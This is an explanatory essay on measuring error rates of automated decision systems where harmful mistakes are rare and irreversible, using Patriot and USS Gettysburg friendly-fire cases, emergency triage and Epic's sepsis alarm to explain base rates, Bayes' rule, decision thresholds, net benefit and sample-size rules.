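# How to evaluate AI systems when harmful errors are rare, disputed and irreversible

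## What makes these decisions hard to evaluate

Evaluating an AI system usually means running it on a set of cases, comparing its outputs with answers people accept as correct, and counting the mistakes. This works well when mistakes are common enough to count, people agree on the answers, the answers are known soon, and a mistake in actual use does little harm. Institutions now use software for decisions where some or all of these conditions fail. Military crews rely on automated equipment to tell an enemy missile from a friendly aircraft. Hospitals use machine learning, in which a program picks up statistical patterns from past cases, to help sort arriving patients by urgency. Social media companies use machine learning to find posts that break their rules. All three have much the same trouble measuring how often the system is wrong.

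### Three decisions

On 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea against drones and cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group. Its crew mistook two F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier for incoming missiles and fired at both. The two people in the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* traces the mistake to several failures. The ship's identification friend or foe equipment, which sends an aircraft a radio query and looks for a coded reply, had been failing on and off, and the sailors on watch did not know it was down. The cruiser had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier's group.

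A crew in this position can err by firing on friendly forces or by not firing on a real missile, and nobody can undo either error after impact. Both errors are discovered quickly. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* recounts that on the night of the Gettysburg incident, someone soon said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio.

Triage is slower. In an American emergency department, a nurse gives each arriving patient a level from 1, the most urgent, to 5. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a system used at three such departments. It uses the patient's age, vital signs, main complaint and medical problems to estimate the chances of intensive care or death in hospital, of emergency surgery, and of admission. It converts these estimates into a recommended level, which the nurse sees within seconds and may accept or ignore. After the departments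 began using the system, the share of visits in the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. Levin, who works for the diagnostics company Danaher, and colleagues treat this as a gain in efficiency, but we can't tell from the figure alone how many of those patients should have had a more urgent level.

The errors here are under-triage, which assigns a level less urgent than the patient needs, and over-triage, which assigns one more urgent. Staff can correct either error while the patient is still in the hospital if they reassess the patient in time, but they cannot undo a delay in treating a stroke. The treating doctor often discovers the error during the same visit. If the patient goes home and gets worse, the hospital may never find out.

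In the third case, Instagram's owner, Meta, permanently disabled an account in 2025. The account had more than 70,000 followers, and two of its posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face. Meta had not reviewed those threats promptly. After the journalist complained to Meta employees she happened to know, a first review removed only a different abusive post, and a later review found the threats. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes this history in *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*. It agreed with the ban and criticised the delay.

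A platform can err by leaving a threat up or by closing the account of someone who broke no serious rule. It can later restore a post or reopen an account, but it cannot give back the time in between. Users and digital rights groups have warned that bans cause financial, political and social harm (Tech Brew, 2026). A user knows at once that their account is gone, but the company learns that the ban was wrong only if its appeals process works. It learns of a missed threat only if the target can get someone to review it.

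### Four separate difficulties

One difficulty is that the harms are rare. *Early death after discharge from emergency departments* (Obermeyer, Cohn and colleagues, 2017) examined insurance claims from Medicare, the American public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. It excluded patients aged 90 or over and those with a known life-limiting illness. Of the 10,093,678 visits that ended with the patient going home, 12,375 (0.12%) were followed by a death within seven days. A hospital that sent home 5,000 such patients a year could expect about six of these deaths, far too few to tell a good year from a bad one.

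Six deaths would not mean six errors, either. Obermeyer and colleagues write that such a death is not evidence of poor care, since a patient can receive good treatment and die anyway. People may know exactly what happened and still not know, or not agree, whether to call it an error. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes destroyed an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Iran accused the United States of doing so deliberately and that American investigators rejected the charge. On 4 December 2026 an American aircraft shot down an American F-16. Phillips (2026), in *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*, reports that the military attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" two days later, while the Pentagon avoided the term "friendly fire". An analyst who searched official records for that term could miss the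 case.

The word "error" is also ambiguous, because it can mean a bad outcome or a bad decision. Navy investigators concluded that the Gettysburg's captain decided wrongly given all the information available to him. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that investigators found no negligence by the crew of a Patriot missile battery that shot down a British jet in 2003. Both cases were friendly fire, but whether they belong in the same count depends on what the evaluator wants to know, which has to be settled before counting.

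Errors can also be discovered late, even when everyone would recognise them on sight. Once Meta's reviewers had looked at the posts about the journalist, no one disputed that they were threats. To learn about deaths after discharge, a hospital may need records it does not hold. Obermeyer and colleagues established causes of death by linking claims to death certificates, but could do so only for visits in 2007 and 2008, because Medicare's administrators then stopped allowing the link. Even when an accident is obvious, its cause can stay hidden for a while. After the Gettysburg incident, the Navy found that the identification problem extended well beyond that cruiser, so other crews had been relying on the same faulty software.

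Irreversible harm limits how evaluators may test a system, as well as making errors more serious. A company can release a film recommendation system, watch what goes wrong and adjust it. If a system launches missiles, evaluators can learn from an actual failure only after it has destroyed an aircraft or done something worse. Near misses help a little, since the incident with the second jet provided evidence about the same failure without anyone being hurt.

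Institutions can partly control how irreversible their decisions are. The Oversight Board complained that, for very serious violations, Meta had no option between its ordinary system of strikes and a permanent ban. The Board thought a fixed-length suspension would sometimes be more proportionate. A suspension would also do less harm than a permanent ban if imposed by mistake.

These difficulties often arrive together, but each can occur alone:

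- A supermarket scanner might misread one barcode in 100,000. The error is rare, but the customer sees the wrong price at the till and gets the money back.
- Reviewers might disagree every day about whether mildly rude posts break a rule. The disputed cases are common, they surface as soon as a user complains, and the platform can put a post back.
- A billing program might overcharge every customer by the same amount until the annual audit. Nobody disputes the error and the company can refund it, but it stays hidden for months.
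- A sorting machine might crush one sound egg in ten in front of the staff. The error is frequent, plain and immediate, and the egg is gone.

Separating these problems matters because they have different remedies. Running more test cases helps find rare errors, but it doesn't resolve disputes over whether a case is labeled correctly. Adding expert reviewers may help with those disputes, but they can't review a death that nobody reported to them.

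### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose a hospital tests a system that flags emergencies among 10,000 patients, ten of whom really have one. The counts below are invented.

| | Emergency | No emergency | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 8 true positives | 100 false positives | 108 |
| Not flagged | 2 false negatives | 9,890 true negatives | 9,892 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Evaluators call the four inner cells a confusion matrix. "Positive" means only that the system flagged the case, and "true" that it was right to do so or to refrain. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all cases in which the condition is present, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. Three other rates come from the same table:

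- Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the system flags: 8 / (8 + 2) = 80%.
- Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that it leaves unflagged: 9,890 / (9,890 + 100) = 99.0%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the condition: 8 / (8 + 100) = 7.4%.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that the system gets right, is 9,898 out of 10,000, or just under 99%. A system that never flags anybody would be right about all 9,990 patients without an emergency and wrong about the other ten, making it 99.9% accurate. The system that misses every emergency therefore scores higher than the one that catches eight in ten. This happens because only one case in 1,000 is positive, so accuracy depends almost entirely on the other 999.

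A program that predicted survival for every patient Obermeyer and colleagues counted as discharged would have been right 99.88% of the time.

Whether false positives or false negatives cause the worst harm depends on the setting. In air defence, where the system looks for enemy missiles, firing on a friendly jet is a false positive. In triage, leaving a patient with a heart attack in the waiting room is a false negative. In content moderation, both kinds of error can cause serious harm, since a wrongful ban is a false positive and a missed threat is a false negative.

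Real figures can look much worse than the invented ones. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, studied 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian emergency departments, where nurses sorted patients using a standard five-level scheme and no AI recommendation. The nurses assigned the two most urgent levels to 65.9% of the patients who went on to need a critical intervention (the sensitivity). Specificity was 83.4% and positive predictive value was 3.3%, meaning that about one in 30 patients at those two levels received such an intervention. Many of the others may still have needed to be seen quickly, so the low predictive value does not by itself show that the nurses rated too many patients as urgent.

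Someone has to decide which patients belong in the "emergency" column. Evaluators don't have direct access to the correct answer for each case, called the ground truth, so they use a reference standard, a procedure whose result they treat as the truth. Sax and colleagues had to build their own. Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses agreed on rules for judging triage decisions by the treatment patients later needed. For example, a patient at level 3 who later needed a life-saving intervention counted as under-triaged. Clinicians who checked 200 records without seeing the rules' results agreed with those results 96% of the time.

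Still, the rules use information that the triage nurse did not have, and Sax and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully account for patients who deteriorated unexpectedly after triage. The records also captured pain and distress poorly. Earlier studies of the same triage scheme used other definitions, and their estimates of the share of wrongly sorted visits ranged from 12% to 45%.

An error rate also needs a denominator, called exposure, which is the number of occasions on which the error could have happened. A careless choice of exposure can make the same record look excellent or alarming. The invented system missed two emergencies among 10,000 patients, or 0.02%, but only ten of those patients had an emergency, so its miss rate is 20%.

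Even a tiny error rate also makes errors likely when a system has enough chances to make them. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot batteries in the 2003 Iraq war created millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft. The same thing happens on a smaller scale when one decision contains many judgements. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, describe a program that inspects large items through up to 30 separate images and is right about each image 95% of the time. For an item with 30 images, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%, if mistakes on different images are independent. If mistakes cluster on a few difficult items, fewer items will contain one, but 95% is still a poor guide to the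 program's accuracy on whole items.

### Systems that advise and systems that act

The triage system that Levin and colleagues describe gives a recommendation to a nurse, who makes the decision. Nine emergency departments in Shanghai use a comparable system, which is the subject of the nurse survey *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*. Other systems act, meaning that their output takes effect without anyone's approval. For example, software may close an account whose owner finds out when trying to log in. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* reports that the Board's concerns about Meta included a lack of human oversight, even on appeals.

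When a system acts on its own outputs, each wrong output is also a wrong decision, so one confusion matrix covers both. A system that advises people needs two, one for its recommendations and one for what people did after seeing them, and the two can differ in either direction. A nurse who overrules a bad recommendation prevents the harm, though the system was still wrong. The reverse happened on the Vincennes, where a test of the computer's data alone would not have caught the error. *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the crew misread the Aegis combat system's data on the airliner's altitude, speed and bearing, and concluded that a slow, climbing aircraft was a fast, descending one.

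In practice, the boundary between human and automated decisions is less clear than an organisation chart suggests. Patriot batteries in 2003 had human operators, yet the Defense Science Board described the operating protocol as largely automatic and noted that operators had been trained to trust the software. Stadelmann and colleagues, drawing on a wider literature about human control of weapons and other machines, argue that human control is not meaningful just because a person is present or has a formal right of veto. A nurse with a full waiting room has the right to disagree with the recommendation on her screen, but an evaluator has to measure how often she does so and whether she does so for the correct patients.

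## Base rates and the cost of each kind of error

The invented hospital system had a specificity of 99.0%, yet only 7.4% of the patients it flagged had an emergency. Only 1 patient in 1,000 had an emergency, so false flags from 1% of the other 999 far outnumbered the correct ones. Evaluators can calculate the share of flags that will be correct, called the positive predictive value, in advance from the system's sensitivity, its specificity and the base rate where it will run.

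### Bayes' rule applied to alarms

Suppose a system examines N cases. Write p for the base rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. N × p cases have the condition, and the system flags N × p × Se of them. The other N × (1 − p) cases do not have it, and the system wrongly flags N × (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) of those. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the true positives divided by all the flags, so N cancels:

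PPV = (p × Se) / (p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp))

This is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The evidence here is the alarm. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, the formula gives:

| Base rate | Positive predictive value | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10 | 89.9% | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 44.7% | 1.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.4% | 12 |
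| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 125 |

The system has the same sensitivity and specificity in every row. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, catching every emergency instead of 80% would raise the predictive value only from 7.4% to 9.1%. To make half the flags correct while still catching 80% of emergencies, the developers would have to cut the false positive rate (1 − Sp) from 1% to 0.08%.

The same rule is easier to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. An alarm multiplies the odds by Se / (1 − Sp), which is 80 in this example. Odds of 1 to 999 become 80 to 999, a probability of 7.4%. A second alarm with the same error rates would multiply the odds by 80 again and raise the probability to 86.5%, if its errors were independent of the first alarm's.

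### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system. Each battery has a radar, a control station and launchers for interceptor missiles. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States and four allies deployed about 60 batteries against ballistic missiles. The batteries had no orders to defend against aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The Defense Science Board reported that the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. The ballistic missiles caused no damage or deaths among coalition forces.

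Patriot batteries also fired at two friendly jets and killed three crew members. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. As the jet descended, the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, summarises what the Royal Air Force inquiry found:

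- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad, because Patriot has to recognise many types around the world, and the Tornado's flight path fitted them.
- The jet did not answer the battery's identification query. The inquiry suspected a power failure that the cockpit instruments might not have shown.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Without a data link to headquarters, the crew lacked the wider air picture and had not loaded the codes for a second way of identifying aircraft.
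- The crew had about a minute to decide.

Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the crew was following its self-defence rules when it fired. The second jet was an American F/A-18, which a battery mistook for a ballistic missile in early April. Two interceptors killed its pilot, Nathan White, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). In a third incident, the pilot of an American jet mistook a Patriot radar for an enemy's and fired on it, injuring no one.

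If each of the 41,000 coalition sorties counts as one chance to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, two mistakes give a specificity of 1 − 2/41,000, or 99.995%. Yet two of the 11 objects that the batteries engaged were friendly, or 18%. Hawley, of the Army Research Laboratory, gives the same figure for Patriot's friendly fire rate in the war and calls that rate unacceptable.

Both figures are correct. There were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile, so even with a tiny false positive rate, mistakes made up a noticeable share of the engagements. If Iraq had fired 900 such missiles and the batteries had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been 0.2% of engagements, rather than the 100% they would have been if Iraq had fired none. The Board thought the largely automatic protocol suited a heavy missile attack, but the crews did not face one. Brookings'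 *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* also treats the case as one with a few real targets among many potential false positives.

But the specificity depends on how exposure is counted. If each of the 60 batteries could have observed each of the 41,000 flights, there were 2.46 million chances to err, and specificity rises to 99.99992%. Specificity falls if many flights never came within range of a battery. Suppose, for illustration, that identification equipment failed on 1% of flights and that both shootdowns came from that group. Two errors in 410 flights is a specificity of 99.5%, which is the relevant figure for a pilot whose transponder has failed. Under all of these assumptions, the share of engagements that were against friendly aircraft stays at 2 in 11.

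An analyst also has to use the same unit throughout. Multiplying the error rate per sortie by 2.46 million observations would give 120 friendly aircraft engaged, when the real number was two.

The base rate explains why such a small error rate mattered, but not what caused the errors. Flight International (2004) reports that British investigators thought the targeting criteria "should have been much tauter" given the known threat from Iraq. MIT professor Theodore Postol suggested to MIT Technology Review that batteries placed close together had picked up one another's radar signals and registered false targets. If he is right, specificity would fall as an army deployed more batteries, and a figure measured with one battery on a test range would be too high.

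The Board wrote that the main identification system had already performed poorly in many exercises, and that it was puzzled why nobody had found the resolve to fix it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a field evaluation in March 2000, and an exercise in April 2002 produced simulated engagements of friendly forces. Dismissing these as a few errors among many correct identifications would have been a mistake, because in a war with very few enemy missiles, even a low error rate can make friendly aircraft a large share of the targets identified as missiles.

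### A hospital alarm for sepsis

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs and can be fatal. Epic Systems, an American medical records software company, built a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes an independent test of the model that researchers in Michigan published in 2021. They checked the scores for 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019 against a definition of sepsis close to the one that federal agencies use. They ignored any score that came after a clinician had begun to respond, since an alarm by then would not help the staff.

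About 6.6% of the stays involved sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12% for an alarm at a score of 6 or more. The formula above gives the same predictive value from the base rate, sensitivity and specificity. The model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, and missed another 1,709 stays with sepsis. Only 183 of the cases it caught were patients who had not received timely antibiotics.

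Epic had reported better results on a common measure of such models, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it, so random guessing would give 0.5. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 for its model, the Michigan researchers found 0.63, and Patel and colleagues, pooling three outside studies, found 0.65. Part of the gap arose because Epic defined sepsis by billing codes and dated its onset by when clinicians intervened. AUROC also does not depend on the base rate, so a hospital could not have worked out from even a correct figure how many of its alarms would be false.

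The Michigan result is now history, although more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using that first version in August 2025. Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits and stays in four health systems. For each system they chose the cut-off score that gave a sensitivity of 60%:

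| Health system | Stays with sepsis | Cut-off score | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

On the same patients and at the same sensitivity, the first version had a predictive value of 7% to 14%, so the update is an improvement, but it still produces roughly three to seven false alarms for every true one. The 60% sensitivity also excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model cannot score them reliably. At Michigan, these patients were 30% of all sepsis cases. If we count them as missed, sensitivity there falls to about 42%.

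MetroHealth had less than half of Michigan's sepsis rate but a better predictive value, which is possible because specificity also differed. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a stronger example among 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. Sepsis was ten times as common in the oldest patients as in the youngest (7.0% against 0.7%), but predictive value was lower in the oldest (13.7% against 22.9%). Specificity was only 67.8% in the oldest patients, compared with 99.2% in the youngest, probably because many old patients have abnormal test results for other reasons. An evaluator who adjusts only the base rate for a new population, and assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, can overestimate or underestimate the predictive value.

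Tuttle and colleagues also faced the Patriot problem of deciding what to count. When they counted each hospital stay as one case and used its highest score, 14.5% of flagged stays involved sepsis. They then counted each hour of each stay as a case and checked whether a high score in the past two hours preceded sepsis within the next eight. Predictive value fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly figure better reflects the experience of a nurse who has to respond to the alerts, while the whole-stay figure suits a hospital deciding which patients to put on a watch list.

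In its reply to the Michigan study, quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic said that a higher cut-off would reduce false positives and suit doctors and nurses. That is true, but a higher cut-off could not have caught any of the 1,709 cases the model missed, and it would probably have missed more. Whether to raise the cut-off depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

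### How sure to be before acting

Let q be the probability that the condition is present in a particular case, given everything known about it. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, each meaning the extra harm compared with the right decision. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_FP, since it does harm only if the condition is absent. Not acting has an expected cost of q × C_FN. Acting is better when

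(1 − q) × C_FP < q × C_FN

which rearranges to

q > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a commander considers a wrongful shot 50 times as bad as letting a missile through. The probability threshold for shooting is then 50 / 51, or 98.0%. At a probability of 95% the crew should hold fire, because the expected harm is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 from shooting and 0.95 from holding fire. If one object in 1,000 is an enemy missile, the evidence has to multiply the odds by about 50,000 to reach this threshold, while an alarm like the one in the first table multiplies them by 80.

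In triage, by contrast, missing an emergency is usually worse than examining a patient who turns out to be fine. If it is 50 times as bad, the threshold for acting is a probability of 1 / 51, or 2.0%. An alarm that is wrong 19 times in 20 would then be well worth answering, because the chance of an emergency is 5%.

By the same reasoning, the Patriot record of engaging nine missiles and two friendly jets was better than never firing only if a wrongful shot was less than 4.5 times as bad as a missed missile (9 / 2). That condition may well have held, since a ballistic missile can kill many more people than a jet carries, and the coalition was worried about chemical warheads. But these totals combine two kinds of target with different records. Nine of the ten objects engaged as ballistic missiles were correctly identified, while the only object that the Board's summary mentions being engaged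 as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. One case is far too few to estimate a rate, but it is a reason to consider separate thresholds for the two.

The rule works only if q is a real probability. A model is calibrated if, for example, the condition is present in about 20% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 20%. Many scores are not probabilities. A score of 60 from the second version of Epic's sepsis model does not mean a 60% risk (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). The cut-offs in the table above ranged from 14 to 37 for the same sensitivity, so one hospital can't simply adopt another's cut-off.

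### Net benefit

A hospital comparing two alarms needs to add up what each would achieve over many patients. Decision-curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, does this with the threshold just derived. Compared with never acting, a system prevents a harm of C_FN for each true positive and causes a harm of C_FP for each false positive. Dividing the total by the number of cases N, and by C_FN, gives the net benefit:

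Net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × t / (1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and t is the threshold. The term t / (1 − t) equals C_FP / C_FN, so a threshold of 10% means one missed case is as bad as nine false alarms. Net benefit is in units of true positives, so a net benefit of 0.004 is worth as much as finding four real cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms.

The analyst calculates this for a range of thresholds and compares the system with two policies that need no software, which are to act on everybody and to act on nobody. Here is the calculation for the 2021 Michigan data, taking a bedside examination as the action and keeping the alarm at a score of 6:

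| Threshold | Follow the alarm | Examine everybody | Examine nobody |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 13.5 | 17.2 | 0 |
| 10% | 4.2 | −37.4 | 0 |
| 15% | −6.2 | −98.4 | 0 |

*Net benefit per 1,000 hospital stays.*

The alarm is the best of these policies only at the middle threshold, or more exactly at thresholds between 5.4%, the share of unflagged stays that involved sepsis, and 12.1%, the share of flagged stays that did. Staff willing to examine 20 patients to find one case of sepsis would do better to examine everyone, and staff willing to examine no more than seven would do better to ignore the alarm. A hospital could have calculated this range from four counts, and the range is more useful than an AUROC of 0.63 for deciding whether to switch the alarm on.

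Even this calculation overstates the alarm's benefit, because it counts every true positive as useful, including patients whose doctors were already treating them. If we count only the 183 patients whose antibiotics were late, 2.6% of the model's flags were useful, or one in 38.

Dutta and colleagues drew decision curves for the second version of the sepsis score, using 198,494 visits and stays in a Massachusetts hospital group. The score had a net benefit only at low thresholds, which apply when false positives do little harm. No cut-off raised its positive predictive value above 50%. The score alone could therefore justify a closer look at a patient, but never a treatment that would harm a patient without sepsis as much as withholding it would harm a patient with sepsis.

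### Waiting as a third choice

So far the choice has been whether to act, but a crew can also keep tracking an object, and a doctor can order a blood test. In 1974 two economics papers independently showed why the option of gathering more information first matters when an action is irreversible: *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, by Claude Henry.

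Suppose a government could dam a valley for a benefit of 10. Left alone, the valley will turn out to be worth either 0 or 18, with equal chances, so its expected value is 9, which is less than the dam's 10. But suppose the government could also wait until it knew the valley's value, though waiting would reduce the dam's benefit to 8. Half the time it would then build the dam and get 8, and half the time it would keep the valley and get 18. The average is 13, which is better than either building now or never building. The first comparison ignored the fact that the government can build the dam later but can't get the valley back once it has built. This argument doesn't depend on an aversion to risk, but it does require that the decision-maker will learn something that could change the decision.

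In the air defence example, suppose the crew is 99% sure that an object is a missile, and a wrongful shot is 50 times as bad as a miss. The probability is above the 98.0% threshold, so firing is better than never firing. If a miss counts as 1, the expected harm is 0.5 for firing and 0.99 for never firing. Now suppose the crew can wait ten seconds and then know for certain what the object is. If the delay gives a real missile a 10% chance of getting through, the expected harm of waiting is 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.1, and waiting is the best choice by far. If that chance is 60%, the expected harm of waiting is about 0.6 and the crew should fire at once. The simple threshold is therefore too low whenever waiting adds little risk and provides useful information.

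The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado faced a version of this choice. According to McCarthy, the inquiry found that the computer might have reclassified the track if the crew had waited. But the crew had reason not to wait, because a real anti-radiation missile would have been heading for a radar, quite possibly their own. Waiting would have helped only if it brought new evidence. The computer had classified the track partly because the aircraft didn't reply to the identification query, so querying the same broken transponder again would have added nothing. Calling a headquarters with a fuller air picture could have added a lot, but this battery could reach its headquarters only through another battery's radio.

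Sepsis is a harder test for the argument, because delaying treatment can also kill. Dutta and colleagues cite research linking each hour's delay with 4% higher mortality. If that is a relative increase, it would raise a 15% risk of death to 15.6%. For a patient with a 12% chance of having sepsis, an hour's wait would then add about 0.07 percentage points to the risk of death, or one death in 1,400 such patients. A test that could show within the hour whether the patient has sepsis might justify that added risk. For a patient who almost certainly has sepsis, the added risk is about eight times as large and the test is unlikely to change the decision.

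Irreversibility may favour acting early here. A doctor can stop antibiotics when the tests come back clear, but can't recover the hours lost by waiting to start them. Antibiotics can also do permanent harm, since a patient can have a severe allergic reaction to the first dose. So the argument from 1974 supports whichever choice leaves more of the others open, which isn't always doing nothing. When every choice rules out some other option, someone still has to compare the losses.

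If a system passes its hardest 10% of cases to a person and is scored only on the other 90%, its error rate will look better even if just as many patients come to harm. Evaluators also have to count the deferred cases and record how long those patients waited and what happened to them.

### Harms that may not share a scale

All of these calculations need a ratio between two harms, and supplying one is open to a serious objection. A wrongful shot kills an allied pilot, while a missed missile may kill soldiers or civilians on the ground. A platform that leaves a threat up endangers the person threatened, while one that bans the wrong user may take away that person's income. These harms differ in kind and fall on different people, and it is hard to see what would make "50 times as bad" true. Someone may reject the number because they think that no exact ratio exists, or that shooting an ally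 is a wrong that a commander may not trade against other losses at all.

The usual reply is that people who refuse to state a ratio still use one. A crew that fires whenever it is at least 90% sure an aircraft is hostile acts as if a wrongful shot were nine times as bad as failing to fire at an enemy. A crew that gives absolute priority to not hitting friendly aircraft can never fire, because no identification is certain.

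This is a good reason to write the ratio down, but it does not show that any particular ratio is right. The 90% might be a programmer's default that no commander considered.

Wong and colleagues found that the second version of the sepsis model beat the first on every measure, at every cut-off and in all four health systems, so a hospital can prefer it without deciding how many false alarms one missed case is worth. When one system misses fewer cases and another raises fewer false alarms, an evaluator can report both error rates and the range of that ratio over which each system is better. In the 2021 Michigan data, following the alarm was the best policy if one missed case was as bad as 8 to 17 unnecessary examinations. Doctors who could never agree on an exact figure might still agree that it lies in that range, which would settle the decision.

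## How many error-free trials are enough

Bayes' rule and net benefit both take a system's error rates as given, but an evaluator has to estimate those rates from a limited number of trials. If errors are rare enough, the trials may not contain any. Zero errors in 50 trials and zero errors in 50,000 both give an estimated error rate of zero, although the second result is much better evidence that errors are rare.

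### The rule of three

Suppose a system makes an error on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, so that an error on one doesn't make an error on another any more or less likely. The chance of no errors in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, evaluators rule out any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies

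(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if a system makes no errors in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n. The bound is about 1% after 300 error-free trials and about 0.1% after 3,000. To show that a system errs less than once in 10,000 trials, an evaluator needs about 30,000 error-free trials.

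The 95% is how often a system with an error rate of exactly one in 10,000 would fail this test. A system that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of meeting the target, because that chance also depends on how likely the system was to meet the target before the test.

The test also fails many systems that meet the target. One that errs once in 20,000 trials, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without an error. At one error in 100,000, the chance is 74%. A system therefore has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing.

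If one error occurs, the evaluator has to ask which values of p would give one error or none at least 5% of the time. The equation becomes

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

and its solution is p ≈ 4.74 / n. For the target of one in 10,000, the requirements are:

| Errors observed | Trials needed |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 |

The evaluator should choose a row before starting. An evaluator who plans to stop at 30,000 trials if there are no errors, but to continue to 47,400 if there is one, gives a system whose error rate equals the target two chances to pass. That system would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

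The number of trials, n, counts only the cases in which the error could occur. To show that a triage system misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, a hospital needs about 300 emergencies with no misses. If one patient in 1,000 has an emergency, the hospital needs to test the system on about 300,000 patients, unless the evaluators deliberately select risky cases.

### Trials that resemble one another

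Suppose evaluators test a program on four patient cases and run it 16 times on each, because its answers vary. They have 64 responses, but a case that confuses the program once will probably confuse it again. Let m be the number of runs per case and ρ the correlation between two runs on the same case. If ρ is 0, repeated runs are no more alike than runs on different cases. If ρ is 1, all 16 runs on a case succeed or fail together. The design effect, which is the factor by which this similarity reduces the information in the sample, is

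1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ρ = 0.5, the 64 responses carry about as much information as 64 / (1 + 15 × 0.5) = 64 / 8.5 ≈ 7.5 independent ones. This number is called the effective sample size. If a program is wrong 10% of the time overall, a ρ of 0.5 means that after one wrong answer on a case, another run of the same case has a 55% chance of being wrong.

Running the program more often on the same cases barely helps. A thousand runs on each would give 4,000 responses but an effective sample size of just under 8, while 64 different cases run once each would give 64. If all 64 responses are correct, treating them as independent gives an upper bound of 4.6% on the error rate, whereas 7.5 independent trials would give about 33%. (The rule of three is inaccurate for so few trials, so these bounds come from the original equation.)

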